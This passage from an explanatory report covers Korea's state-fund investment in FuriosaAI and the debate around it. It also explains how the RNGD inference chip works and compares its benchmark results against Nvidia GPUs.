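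But those data centres may well use other companies' chips. The largest approval in November, worth 2.2 trillion won, went to a Hyundai Motor Group company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to the group's carmakers. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund is providing 216 billion won of the equity and 1 trillion won of the loans. That is more than three times what it invested in FuriosaAI, and it will help pay for GPUs, which FuriosaAI hopes to replace with its own chips.

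### The debate over state investment

Supporters of the fund's AI investments first cite security of supply. 유 linked the three companies to a strategy of reducing Korea's dependence on Nvidia, and noted that all three make basic technology rather than consumer services. A Korean designer would give the country's data centres another source of chips if Nvidia put other customers first or a foreign government restricted exports. But Korean ownership helps more with price and customer priority than with a physical shortage, because TSMC makes RNGD in Taiwan, and a crisis there could stop supplies of FuriosaAI's chips as well as Nvidia's.

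Lee Eok-won, the regulator's chairman, puts more weight on how long AI companies take to produce results. In Digital Today's *FSC steps up sovereign AI drive with advanced industry outreach*, he said that they need venture capital and patient capital because the industry seldom produces quick results. FuriosaAI, founded in 2017, fits this argument well because it began mass-producing RNGD only in 2026, and many venture funds have to return money to their investors within about ten years. The National Growth Fund's indirect arm has a separate category for investments of ten years or more.

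The third argument is that public money attracts private money. FuriosaAI's round brought in about 400 billion won from investors outside the three state institutions, but it is hard to tell how much of that the fund attracted. Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected* reported interest from Korean private investors in April, before the fund had committed anything. By then, however, the press was already treating the fund as a likely investor, and the private half of the money was still to be raised when the committee decided in May. Some investors may have joined because they expected the state to follow, and others would probably have invested anyway.

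The most familiar objection to the fund is that governments are bad at picking winners. Kim Ki-tae acknowledged that people outside the fund question the prospects of individual companies and that rival firms compete hard for its money. He replied that the real contest is between countries, so Koreans should not waste energy fighting each other. This doesn't answer the objection, because a national effort can also back the wrong company. A better reply is that the fund has invested in both FuriosaAI and Rebellions, so it doesn't have to know which has the better chip. The drawback is that each company gets less money than it would if the fund backed only one, and developing an advanced chip is very expensive.

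Politicians' interest in FuriosaAI makes the selection harder to judge from outside. Lee Jae-myung visited the company in April 2025 while running for president, as did the trade minister in February 2026 and Lee Eok-won on 12 May, 16 days before the committee's decision. Such visits are normal for a prominent start-up, and FuriosaAI's technology had attracted a takeover offer from Meta well before the fund existed. Still, a committee would have found it awkward to reject a company that both the president and the head of the regulator had singled out.

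Kim Sang-bong, an economics professor at Hansung University, worries more about loans. In Daum's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund*, he warned that weak small companies might use low-interest loans to refinance old debts instead of investing in growth. He wanted stricter standards for choosing companies and more direct investment. His criticism therefore applies to the 50 trillion won that the fund plans to lend, but supports direct investments like the one in FuriosaAI if the companies are chosen well.

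Foreign competitors have a different complaint, that the funding favours a domestic company over them. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, classes the Export-Import Bank's purchase as a subsidy to a single firm and rates it "certainly harmful" in *Eximbank provides KRW 20 billion for AI semiconductor firm FuriosaAI* (2026). The rating concerns the disadvantage to foreign companies, so it is little guide to whether the investment is good for Korea. By the same logic, the National Growth Fund's stake, which is more than 18 times as large, would raise the same objection.

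A state investor may also push up the price, because it has aims besides profit and can accept a lower return. If the 820 billion won had been invested at a pre-money valuation of 2 trillion won instead of about 3 trillion, the fund would own 13.1% of FuriosaAI instead of 9.7%. Some evidence suggests that the fund did not inflate the price. KoreaTechDesk reported an expected valuation of around 3 trillion won in January, four months before the committee's decision, and foreign firms with no duty to support Korean industrial policy later invested $110 million. But those firms also knew that a state with a large stake would be reluctant to let FuriosaAI fail, which makes a high price easier to accept.

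The public carries much of the risk. If FuriosaAI failed, the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund would still owe its bondholders, and the state guarantees those bonds. The government set aside 1 trillion won in its 2026 budget to absorb the programme's first losses. If that reserve covers direct investments, losing the whole FuriosaAI stake would use up 37% of it. However, the stake is only about 0.5% of the 75 trillion won public fund, so the programme could easily absorb the loss. The larger danger is that many of the programme's AI investments fail together, because they all depend on continued heavy spending on AI.

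### Weaker demand from individual savers

The government also lets individuals invest through a retail product, but demand weakened during 2026. The first offering, in May, sold about 87% of its 600 billion won on the first day and the rest within five business days. A second 600 billion won went on sale on 30 September, and by 10 a.m. the major banks had sold only about 10% of their allocations, according to *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns* (Jun, 2026).

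Losses in the first offering probably discouraged some buyers. The funds invest heavily in Kosdaq, Korea's market for smaller and younger companies, whose index fell by 30% between 22 May and 14 September. The funds fell as low as 3.9% below their starting value, but by late September they were about half a percent above it. The state contributed 240 billion won, a sixth of the combined 1.44 trillion won, to absorb losses before savers' money does, but this did not prevent the temporary fall in the funds' quoted value.

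New rules also slowed the second sale. Earlier buyers could not buy again, and the regulator reserved half of the offering for people on lower incomes during the first week, up from a fifth in May. Banks and regulators still expected the offering to sell out, and they argued that a few months is too short to judge investments of this kind.

The 370 billion won invested in FuriosaAI did not come from retail savers. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund can keep selling state-guaranteed bonds, so slower sales of the retail product don't threaten its ability to make similar investments in 2027.

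## How the RNGD chip runs AI models

RNGD's speed depends mainly on how many multiplications it can do each second and how quickly it can fetch numbers from memory. Its arithmetic units stay in use while the chip processes a long prompt, but they are mostly idle while it generates the answer because data arrives from memory too slowly.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In the first phase of inference, called prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt before it writes anything, so the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together. It fetches each parameter, or weight, from memory once and applies it to every token. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip does 2,000 multiplications with each weight it fetches, so arithmetic usually limits the speed.

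In the second phase, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. For a single user, it does only one multiplication with each weight it fetches, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate tokens.

The chip also saves some intermediate results for every token in the conversation so it doesn't have to calculate them again. It keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache. Each user has a separate cache, which grows with the conversation, and the chip reads it every time it generates a token.

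### RNGD's specifications

FuriosaAI sells RNGD as a card that fits a standard server slot and as a complete server with eight cards. Most of the figures below come from two of the company's product pages, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card* and *Furiosa NXT RNGD Server*.

| | One card | Server with eight cards |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3 memory | 48 GB | 384 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.5 TB/s | 12 TB/s |
| On-chip memory | 256 MB | 2 GB |
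| 8-bit operations per second | 512 trillion | 4,096 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second | 256 trillion | 2,048 trillion |
| Power | 180 W | 3,000 W |

The 5-nanometre chip has 40 billion transistors on 653 square millimetres of silicon, according to *RNGD* (Paik, 2024), the chief executive's Hot Chips presentation. The server's fans cool the card, which has no fan of its own. Many powerful GPUs need liquid cooling, which older data centres often lack.

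Paik gave RNGD's power as 150 watts in 2024, and FuriosaAI's developer documentation also lists 150, but the product page now lists 180. The 180-watt figure is better for a whole card, because *FuriosaAI RNGD* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured a card drawing 181 watts while running a language model. The chip itself used 159 of those watts.

The 180-watt figure for an RNGD card is an average. In a thread on its forum, *Mismatch of known TDP and results from furiosa-smi in RNGD*, FuriosaAI described it as a target for long-term power use under heavy load. A user who had tested an early sample asked whether a card could briefly draw 300 to 450 watts. FuriosaAI has since given server administrators a way to set a limit in watts. The server's 3,000 watts works out to 375 watts per card because its ordinary processors, memory and fans need power too. Comparisons that use 180 watts for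 RNGD leave out any brief peaks and the power used by the rest of the server.

Paik put the speed of the on-chip memory at 384 TB/s, which is 256 times the speed of the HBM3. The product pages don't mention this speed, and Paik's figure probably includes the small memories right next to the arithmetic units. The main on-chip memory consists of 512 blocks that each deliver up to 128 GB/s, or about 66 TB/s in all, which is still more than 40 times as fast as HBM3.

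### How fast the chip can go

The model in the earlier example has 8 billion one-byte parameters, so it takes up 8 GB. RNGD can read 1.5 TB/s, so one pass over the weights takes at least 5.3 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most about 187 tokens per second. The 256 MB of on-chip memory can't raise this limit because it holds only about 3% of the model.

Generating one token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 16 billion operations. At 512 trillion operations per second, this arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the pass.

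Batching uses those idle units because the chip applies each weight it fetches to one token per user. Each pass in the table takes as long as the slower of the two jobs, and the table leaves out the KV caches for now.

| Users in the batch | Fetching the weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 ms | 0.03 ms | 187 | 187 |
| 16 | 5.3 ms | 0.5 ms | 187 | 3,000 |
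| 64 | 5.3 ms | 2 ms | 187 | 12,000 |
| 171 | 5.3 ms | 5.3 ms | 187 | 32,000 |
| 512 | 5.3 ms | 16 ms | 62 | 32,000 |

Up to about 170 users, each extra user barely slows the others. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit, so total output stops rising and everyone's answers slow down as more users join.

The KV caches make this much harder. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, stores about 65,000 numbers for every token of a conversation. At one byte each, a 4,000-token conversation takes up 262 MB. The weights take up 8 GB of the card's 48 GB, which leaves room for about 150 such conversations, so the card runs out of memory before it reaches 170 users. The chip also has to read all of those caches on every pass, along with the weights. A pass then takes about 32 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 for the weights alone, and total output falls to about 4,750 tokens per second, roughly a sixth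 of what it would be without the caches. *Implementing HBM3 in RNGD* says FuriosaAI chose HBM3 partly because it has room for more cache, and so for larger batches.

Measured output is even lower. In early tests with the same model, Choi and colleagues got 3,265 tokens per second from one card, about a tenth of the table's maximum.

The same reasoning applies to prefill, because the chip processes a prompt of 2,000 tokens much like a batch of 2,000 users. Processing time should therefore depend mainly on memory speed for prompts shorter than about 170 tokens, and on arithmetic speed for longer ones. *TCP* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which FuriosaAI's engineers introduced the chip's design, reports results that fit this. Its first author is Kim Han-joon, the company's chief technology officer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the wait before the first token of the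 answer was 8 milliseconds with a 128-token prompt and 65 milliseconds with a 2,048-token prompt. The longer prompt has 16 times as many tokens but takes only about eight times as long. Its arithmetic alone would take about 56 milliseconds at full speed, so the chip would be working close to its limit.

These numbers probably came from simulation. FuriosaAI received its first RNGD samples in May 2024, only weeks before the conference, and first showed the chip running a language model in July.

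### What a tensor contraction is

FuriosaAI calls RNGD's design a Tensor Contraction Processor. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one, a table has two, and a stack of tables has three. To contract two tensors, the chip multiplies matching numbers along a dimension they share and adds up the products, which removes that dimension from the result.

Suppose two users each have one token, which the model represents with two numbers: (1, 2) for the first user and (3, 4) for the second. The weights are a table with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The contraction gives:

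- First user: 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- Second user: 3×5 + 4×7 = 43, and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

This is ordinary matrix multiplication, the simplest common contraction. If each user had three tokens instead of one, the input would have three dimensions: users, tokens and the numbers for each token. In symbols, with b for the user, l for the token, e for the dimension that disappears and f for the output, the calculation is:

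Y[b, l, f] = Σₑ X[b, l, e] × W[e, f]

The formula doesn't specify the order of the multiplications or where to keep the numbers. Those choices greatly affect speed and power use, because moving a number across a chip often takes more energy than multiplying it.

Many AI chips do contractions by splitting them into matrix multiplications of a fixed size. Paik's slides use the example of a 128-by-128 grid of arithmetic units, as in some versions of Google's TPU. If an operation produces only 80 columns, 48 of the grid's 128 columns, or 37.5% of its capacity, go unused. RNGD's compiler can instead arrange the 80 columns as ten steps of eight, which fit the chip's units exactly.

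GPUs use much smaller matrix units, so they waste less capacity on awkwardly shaped matrices. But a smaller unit uses each number in fewer calculations, so the chip has to move data more often. FuriosaAI's design is meant to avoid both problems by using small units that can also work together as a large one.

In a post about the mathematics, FuriosaAI acknowledges that tensor contraction does not improve efficiency unless the hardware is built for it. The hardware also calculates in fixed groups of up to 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers, so some tensor shapes still fit better than others.

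### How RNGD reuses data

RNGD has eight processing elements that can each work as a separate small processor, so cloud companies can divide one card among up to eight customers. Each element contains 64 working slices, plus a spare that lets FuriosaAI use chips with a minor manufacturing defect. A slice has half a megabyte of memory and eight engines that each multiply 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the results, a billion times a second. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, the 512 slices do about 524 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the advertised 512 trillion.

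A network connects the slices of each element, and software sets its routes before an operation starts. The network can send the same data to every slice so that they work as one large unit, or split them into groups that work on different things.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with attention, the step in which a model works out which earlier tokens matter to the current one. Each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and the model multiplies queries by keys to see how well they match. In the example there are 256 tokens, and each of 16 slices holds 16 of the keys:

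1. A slice reads one query from its memory and sends it to its eight engines, which compare it with eight keys.
2. The slice keeps the query for another cycle and compares it with its other eight keys.
3. The query moves to the next slice, which does the same with its own 16 keys, and so on through all 16 slices.

The chip therefore does 256 comparisons after reading the query from memory once. It can also keep weights in place while inputs stream past them, or hold a running total next to the engine that adds to it. Which method saves the most memory traffic depends on the operation.

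While the slices work on one part of the model, a separate unit copies the next part from HBM3 into on-chip memory. In a long prefill, the copying finishes well before the arithmetic and adds no time, but in decode the arithmetic finishes first and the chip waits for the copy.

Data reuse helps prefill and large batches more than it helps a single user, because the chip can't receive weights faster than 1.5 TB/s. Reuse can still save power during decode.

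### What the compiler decides

RNGD's hardware makes few decisions while it runs. A GPU uses caches to guess which data it will need again, and its hardware chooses which task to run next. On RNGD the compiler plans nearly all of this in advance, in five stages:

1. It breaks the model into basic operations.
2. It groups operations that can run together without sending data back to memory.
3. It chooses where to put each tensor and in what order to do the calculations.
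4. It translates these choices into hardware commands.
5. It schedules the commands and assigns memory to them.

The third stage is the most distinctive. Suppose the compiler is spreading a batch of four users across four slices. If it gives each slice one user, each slice can finish its own sums but needs a copy of all the weights. If it instead gives each slice a quarter of the numbers for every user, each slice needs only a quarter of the weights, but the chip has to add together partial results from all four. The best choice also depends on the next operation, because the chip loses time rearranging data if one operation leaves it in a layout that the next can't use.

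Because the hardware behaves predictably, the compiler can estimate the time and power of each option without running it. When Kim and colleagues compared many ways of running one attention layer, some took about as long as others but used noticeably more power. The fastest option used more power than some slower ones, so an operator with a strict power limit might choose a slower one.

Planning is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks called experts but use only a few for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses four per token. The model selects those four only as it runs, so the compiler can't know in advance which memory locations the chip will read. FuriosaAI's Sanguk Park (2025), in *Serving gpt-oss-120b at 5.8 ms TPOT with two RNGD cards*, describes statistical models that predict how fast the memory will deliver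 weights from those locations.

FuriosaAI replaced an important part of the software in June 2026. The earlier version first broke a model into operations so small that the compiler had to identify each matrix multiplication again before optimising it. According to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK 2026.3* (2026), engineers now describe models in a new language, TCL, which keeps contractions such as matrix multiplications whole and lets engineers reuse building blocks across many models. The company publishes precompiled files, and a customer who has adjusted a supported model's weights can usually run it with the existing file.

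Later software has made the same chips more efficient, which benefits customers who already own cards. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK Release 2026.4.0* reports that tokens per watt rose by 2% to 138% across 18 models compared with the previous version, with the largest gain for gpt-oss-120b. The earlier software therefore achieved less than half the tokens per watt the hardware was capable of with that model, so a test result for RNGD means little without the software version.

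### Splitting a model across cards

A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each needs 70 GB for its weights alone, so it doesn't fit on a 48 GB card. FuriosaAI's *Model Parallelism* describes how its software can use several:

- Tensor parallelism gives every card a part of every layer. The cards work on the same token together, which makes each answer faster, but they have to exchange results constantly.
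- Pipeline parallelism gives each card a different set of layers. The cards exchange little data, but each token still has to pass through them one after another.
- Data parallelism puts a complete copy of the model on each card or group of cards and divides the users among them. This raises total output but does nothing for a model that is too large for one copy's share of the memory.

Tensor parallelism is most useful for quick answers because it combines the cards' memory bandwidth. Four RNGD cards can together read 6 TB/s, so one user of the 70-billion-parameter model could get up to about 86 tokens per second, compared with 43 on two cards.

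The link between cards limits this gain. RNGD cards communicate over PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, at up to 64 GB/s in each direction, about a twenty-third of the speed of each card's memory. Nvidia's most powerful GPUs have a dedicated connection called NVLink. Kentino's *Inference Clusters*, a hardware vendor's guide, lists NVLink at 900 GB/s for the H100 and PCIe at 128 GB/s, counting both directions. The developers of vLLM, widely used software for running models, say that tensor parallelism needs fast links like NVLink.

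The slower link matters more when the cards process a prompt than during decode. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and with tensor parallelism the cards usually combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times per pass. Each time, they combine 8,192 numbers per token. If each number takes two bytes and four cards use a standard exchange method, each card sends about 4 MB per token. During decode, sending that takes 0.06 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes nearly 12, although starting 160 separate exchanges adds some delay. For a 2,000-token prompt, each card sends almost 8 GB, which takes about 123 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 137. If the software didn't do both at the same time, the user would wait almost twice as long for the first token.

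FuriosaAI's software does overlap them, but it could not split layers across cards until 2025. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK 2025.3 boosts RNGD performance with multichip scaling and more* announced the feature and says the new software raised average output for Llama 3.3 70B by up to three times. The split is fixed when the model is compiled, so splitting layers across a different number of cards requires a different compiled file.

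Storing weights in four bits instead of eight halves the memory they need. Park writes that gpt-oss-120b needs at least 60 GB, which fits on two cards, and FuriosaAI demonstrated it on two, generating one token every 5.8 milliseconds. But FuriosaAI's user guide, *GPT-OSS*, specifies four cards, which leave much more room for users' caches. K-EXAONE, LG AI Research's 236-billion-parameter model, also runs on four. Its weights take up at least 118 GB of the cards' combined 192 GB.

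The largest models do not fit in one eight-card server, which has 384 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 500 GB, even with four-bit weights. Two servers would have enough memory, but the standard network ports on each carry about 12.5 GB/s in total, a fifth of the speed of the link between cards. Customers can order different network equipment, so this speed limit is partly a matter of cost.

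### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

RNGD's clearest strength is its memory bandwidth per watt. At 180 watts, it delivers about 8.3 GB/s per watt, compared with about 4.8 for Nvidia's H100, which reads 3.35 TB/s and is rated at 700 watts. Kim and colleagues attribute the chip's higher output per watt to this ratio. So a good part of its advantage in decode comes from pairing fast memory with a modest, slow-running chip, which a competitor could do without tensor contraction.

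Memory capacity is a more serious weakness. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same kind of PCIe link, reads its memory only slightly faster than RNGD but has 96 GB, according to Lenovo Press. A customer may therefore need two RNGD cards where one of Nvidia's would do. The latest software can move unused KV caches to the server's ordinary memory, although the feature is still experimental. Fetching the 262 MB cache from the earlier example over PCIe takes about 4 milliseconds, while recalculating it takes at least 125, so the feature could help a lot when users return to long conversations.

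The chip also predates some of the number formats that new models use. The RTX PRO 6000 can compute directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers. RNGD's only 4-bit format is integer, so it must convert the 4-bit floating-point weights of gpt-oss-120b as they arrive. The example program in FuriosaAI's *Generate more tokens per watt* converts them to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. This keeps the memory saving, but 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the 8-bit speed. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, arithmetic then becomes the limit at about 43 users instead of 171.

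RNGD can't skip individual multiplications by zero, which some chips do to save time. Kim and colleagues left this feature out to save area and power, and argued that using fewer bits per weight works better for language models. The chip also divides work most easily by powers of two. One of the main dimensions of Llama 2 7B is not a power of two, so the chip has to pad it with zeros, which wastes some capacity.

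For each new token, RNGD calculates scores and by default sends them over PCIe to the server's CPU, which uses them to pick the token. Experimental software can pick the token on RNGD instead.

RNGD also supports speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This produces more than one token each time the chip reads the large model's weights, the step that limits speed for a single user. Speculative decoding does not yet work with several other RNGD features, including the one that makes a model answer in a fixed data format, which software agents often need.

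The design also depends heavily on the compiler, because the hardware has few ways to correct a poor plan while the model runs. FuriosaAI's *Supported Models* lists popular families such as Llama, EXAONE and gpt-oss, but engineers may have to write missing building blocks before a model with a new structure can run. Customers can write their own in TCL, though few programmers outside the company have experience with it.

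## How RNGD compares with Nvidia's chips in tests

In tests published in 2026, four RNGD cards produced about as many tokens as four of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards while using less power. FuriosaAI measured up to twice Nvidia's output per kilowatt in its own tests, but only 1.3 to 1.5 times in a test it ran with a partner company. No independent tester had published a benchmark by the end of October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). None of the 2026 tests covers Nvidia's fastest chips.

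| Date | Model and number format | RNGD cards | GPU compared | Main result for RNGD | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-J 6B, 8-bit | 1 | L40S | 1.6 times the queries per watt | FuriosaAI |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 3.5, 7.8B and 32B, format not given | Up to 4 | Unnamed older GPUs | 2.25 times the performance per watt | LG AI Research |
| September 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, 4-bit | 2 | None | 5.8 ms per token | FuriosaAI |
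| Undated datasheet | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 40 | H100 and L40S | 1.5 to 3.5 times the tokens per rack | FuriosaAI |
| April 2026 | Qwen3-32B, format not given | 4 | 4 RTX PRO 6000 | 1.8 to 2 times the users per kilowatt | FuriosaAI |
| August 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | 4 | 4 RTX PRO 6000 | 1.3 to 1.5 times the tokens per watt | FuriosaAI and Lablup |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | 4 | 4 RTX PRO 6000 | Up to 2 times the tokens per kilowatt | FuriosaAI |

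### The tests of 2024 and 2025

When FuriosaAI unveiled RNGD in 2024, it compared the chip with Nvidia's mid-range L40S instead of the faster H100 or B100, as ServeTheHome noted. On slides for a conference that year, FuriosaAI (2024) reported 11.5 queries per second for RNGD at 185 watts and 12.3 for the L40S at 320 watts. RNGD therefore handled about 60% more queries per second per watt. The test followed an MLPerf scenario, but MLPerf had not verified the result.

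According to the same slides, a rack of seven RNGD servers would produce 3.5 times as many tokens as one Nvidia DGX H100 server when running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The server FuriosaAI now sells uses 3 kilowatts, so only five fit within a 15-kilowatt limit, which would cut the ratio to 2.5.

LG AI Research tested RNGD on its own EXAONE 3.5 models before adopting the chip in July 2025. According to FuriosaAI's announcement, RNGD delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of LG's GPU system. The announcement doesn't name the GPU or explain how LG measured power. In its funding announcement later that month, FuriosaAI called the rival chips "legacy GPUs", so RNGD probably beat an older generation. LG was choosing hardware for its own services, so it had good reason to test carefully, but it also agreed to help sell RNGD servers.

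RNGD's 2.25-fold lead over older GPUs doesn't show that it is ahead of newer ones. Nvidia reports that its B200 produces more than four times as many tokens per GPU on Llama 3.3 70B as the previous-generation H200.

LG also ran the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE on four cards for a single user and got 60 tokens per second with a context window of 4,000 tokens and 50 with a window of 32,000. The four cards' combined memory speed would allow at most 187 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, or 94 with 16-bit weights, so the faster result was about a third of the limit if LG used 8-bit weights and about two thirds if it used 16-bit weights.

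The gpt-oss-120b demonstration took place at the opening of OpenAI's Seoul office. The two cards generated a token every 5.8 milliseconds, or about 172 per second, and each drew less than 180 watts, according to FuriosaAI (2025). That speed is far faster than anyone reads, and the demonstration shows that a large open model can run quickly on little power. But FuriosaAI didn't run a GPU for comparison, and the speed of one answer is a poor measure of how many people could use the cards at once.

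### The 2026 tests against the RTX PRO 6000

FuriosaAI says its customers consider the RTX PRO 6000 the best-value Nvidia card for models of around 32 billion parameters. The company's *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026) reports how many users each system could serve at once while guaranteeing each user a minimum speed. Per kilowatt, RNGD served 1.8 times as many users as the Nvidia system at 20 tokens per second, 1.9 times as many at 30 and twice as many at 40.

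Counting users this way can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in the number of users served. With February's software, four RNGD cards produced about 750 tokens per second for 32 users, or 23 each. By mid-March they produced 1,100, or 34 each. Output rose by 47%, but the number of users the cards could serve at 30 tokens per second rose from 5.8 to 47.5, because the older software had fallen just short of that minimum.

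Another version of the post, with the same date, has much higher figures. FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026) uses minimum speeds of 30 to 50 tokens per second, and the 7.4× figure comes from the 50-token minimum. Both versions include a 30-token minimum, but even there RNGD's lead per kilowatt is 2.2× in one and 1.9× in the other.

The figures in the more modest version are also inconsistent. An eight-card RNGD server uses 3 kilowatts and the equivalent Nvidia server uses 6.6, so if the cards were equally fast, RNGD would serve 2.2 times as many users per kilowatt. A ratio of 2 at 40 tokens per second implies that RNGD served about 9% fewer users per card. Yet in an example in the same post, an RNGD server has 46 users and an Nvidia server has 41. An exhibitor page for the trade fair IFA Berlin attributes the 1.8 to 2 range to "independent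 benchmarks", but the numbers match FuriosaAI's own.

The August test is better evidence. FuriosaAI ran it with Lablup, whose Backend.AI software manages AI chips in data centres. At 256 simultaneous requests, RNGD produced 95% of the GPUs' output, according to FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026). Across the whole test, it drew 30% to 44% less power. Based on the servers' rated power, the saving would be 55%, so the GPUs probably drew well below their maximum during the test. Lablup is a partner and wants RNGD to succeed on its platform, but the result is easier to believe because it is less flattering than FuriosaAI's other figures.

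RNGD also started answering sooner. In the Lablup test, with up to 32 simultaneous requests, users waited less than a second for the first token on RNGD and more than 2.9 seconds on the GPUs. In the April test, at 30 tokens per second, the wait was 1.1 to 2.1 seconds on RNGD and 2.7 to 4.4 seconds on Nvidia's chips. Operators can adjust GPU software to start answers sooner by giving up some total output, so different settings might narrow the gap.

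In October, FuriosaAI's funding announcement repeated that RNGD matches the output per card of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 and serves twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie (2026), in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*, objected that the announcement gave no model, batch size, number format or speed limit. The product page gives some of these details: FuriosaAI tested Qwen3-32B in 8-bit format, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, using its October software on RNGD and vLLM 0.28.0 on the GPUs. It measured four-card systems and scaled the results up to eight-card servers. Nexithon Technologies reported that in one configuration each user got 78 tokens per second from RNGD and 85 from Nvidia's card.

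RNGD comes within 5% to 10% of the RTX PRO 6000's speed on this model. Its lower power use is fairly well supported, since LG, Lablup and FuriosaAI all found it. Only FuriosaAI's figures support the claim of twice the output per kilowatt.

### How the method changes the result

In FuriosaAI's April figures for 30 tokens per second, RNGD's advantage over Nvidia depends heavily on how power is measured. A 15-kilowatt rack holds either five RNGD servers, which served 474 users, or two Nvidia servers, which served 187. That is about 95 users per RNGD server and 94 per Nvidia server. The table compares the same result in five ways, using 180 watts for an RNGD card and 600 for an RTX PRO 6000.

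| Basis of comparison | RNGD | RTX PRO 6000 | RNGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per card | 11.9 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Users per kilowatt, cards only | 65.8 | 19.5 | 3.4 |
| Users per kilowatt, whole server | 31.6 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Users per 15 kW rack | 474 | 187 | 2.5 |
| Users per 20 kW rack | 569 | 281 | 2.0 |

The cards-only figure makes RNGD look better against Nvidia than a whole-server figure would, because processors, fans and memory use about half of the RNGD server's power but only about a quarter of the Nvidia server's. The rack figures vary unevenly because a rack can hold only whole servers. At 15 kilowatts, a rack holds two Nvidia servers and leaves 1.8 kilowatts unused, while at 20 kilowatts it holds three and uses almost all the power.

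Operators can also run the GPU at lower power. Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)* reports tests in which limiting the card to 450 watts instead of 600 left it with 91% of its speed on Qwen3-32B. If it could also serve 91% as many users, RNGD's lead in users per kilowatt of server power would fall from 2.2 times to 2.0 times. Nvidia also makes a 300-watt workstation version with the same 96 GB of memory, which appears in Joshua8 AI's *vLLM v0.16.0 Delivers Up to 20% Higher Throughput on Blackwell GPUs*. A server with eight of those would need roughly 4.2 kilowatts, and if it served 80% as many users, RNGD's lead would be 1.8 times.

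The choice of rival can matter even more. In its server datasheet, FuriosaAI gives the output of a 15-kilowatt rack running Llama 3.1 8B:

| Hardware in the rack | Tokens per second | RNGD's lead |
|---|---|---|
| RNGD | 49,412 | |
| H100 PCIe | 32,957 | 1.5 |
| L40S | 18,425 | 2.7 |
| H100 SXM | 14,095 | 3.5 |

The H100 SXM is a faster version of the chip than the H100 PCIe, but it comes last in the per-rack comparison because its server uses 10.2 kilowatts. Only one server fits within the rack's power limit, which leaves a third of the power unused. RNGD outperforms the SXM by a factor of 3.5 per rack, the figure FuriosaAI advertises, and by a factor of 2.4 per kilowatt that the servers use.

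Small batches also favour RNGD. An H100 SXM has nearly four times RNGD's arithmetic speed but only a little over twice its memory speed, so it needs more simultaneous users to reach full output. The datasheet doesn't give the batch size, but its total is about 1,240 tokens per second per RNGD card. Choi and colleagues got 3,265 from one card with the same model, which suggests the datasheet test ran with fairly few users.

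The August and October tests may understate Nvidia's advantage because they used 8-bit numbers, so the RTX PRO 6000 gained nothing from its 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia says one RTX PRO 6000 using its 4-bit format gives up to three times the performance per dollar of H100s using 8-bit, although part of that comes from the card's lower price. RNGD has no equivalent 4-bit arithmetic, so a 4-bit test would probably help Nvidia more when many users share the cards.

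Long conversations would favour Nvidia as well. Qwen3-32B stores about 131,000 numbers per token, so at one byte each, a 32,000-token conversation takes 4.2 GB. Four RNGD cards have 160 GB left after loading the model, enough for 38 such conversations. Four RTX PRO 6000 cards have room for 84, but their memory speed would limit them to about 69 at 20 tokens per second per user. In that case, RNGD's lead per kilowatt would be only about 1.2 times. Neither system would reach these limits in practice, but FuriosaAI's 1,000-token prompts avoid RNGD's main weakness.

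### RNGD and Nvidia's current products

Rojas (2026) pointed out in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall* that the RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation-class GPU. Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs use HBM, as RNGD does, and have far more of it.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Rated power | Memory speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNGD | 48 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 180 W | 8.3 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 600 W | 2.7 GB/s |
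| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | 6.9 GB/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W | 8.0 GB/s |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | 5.7 GB/s |

RNGD's memory speed per watt is about three times that of the RTX PRO 6000, which uses a cheaper kind of memory called GDDR7. The advantage almost disappears against the B200. The B200 also has NVLink, which RNGD and the RTX PRO 6000 lack.

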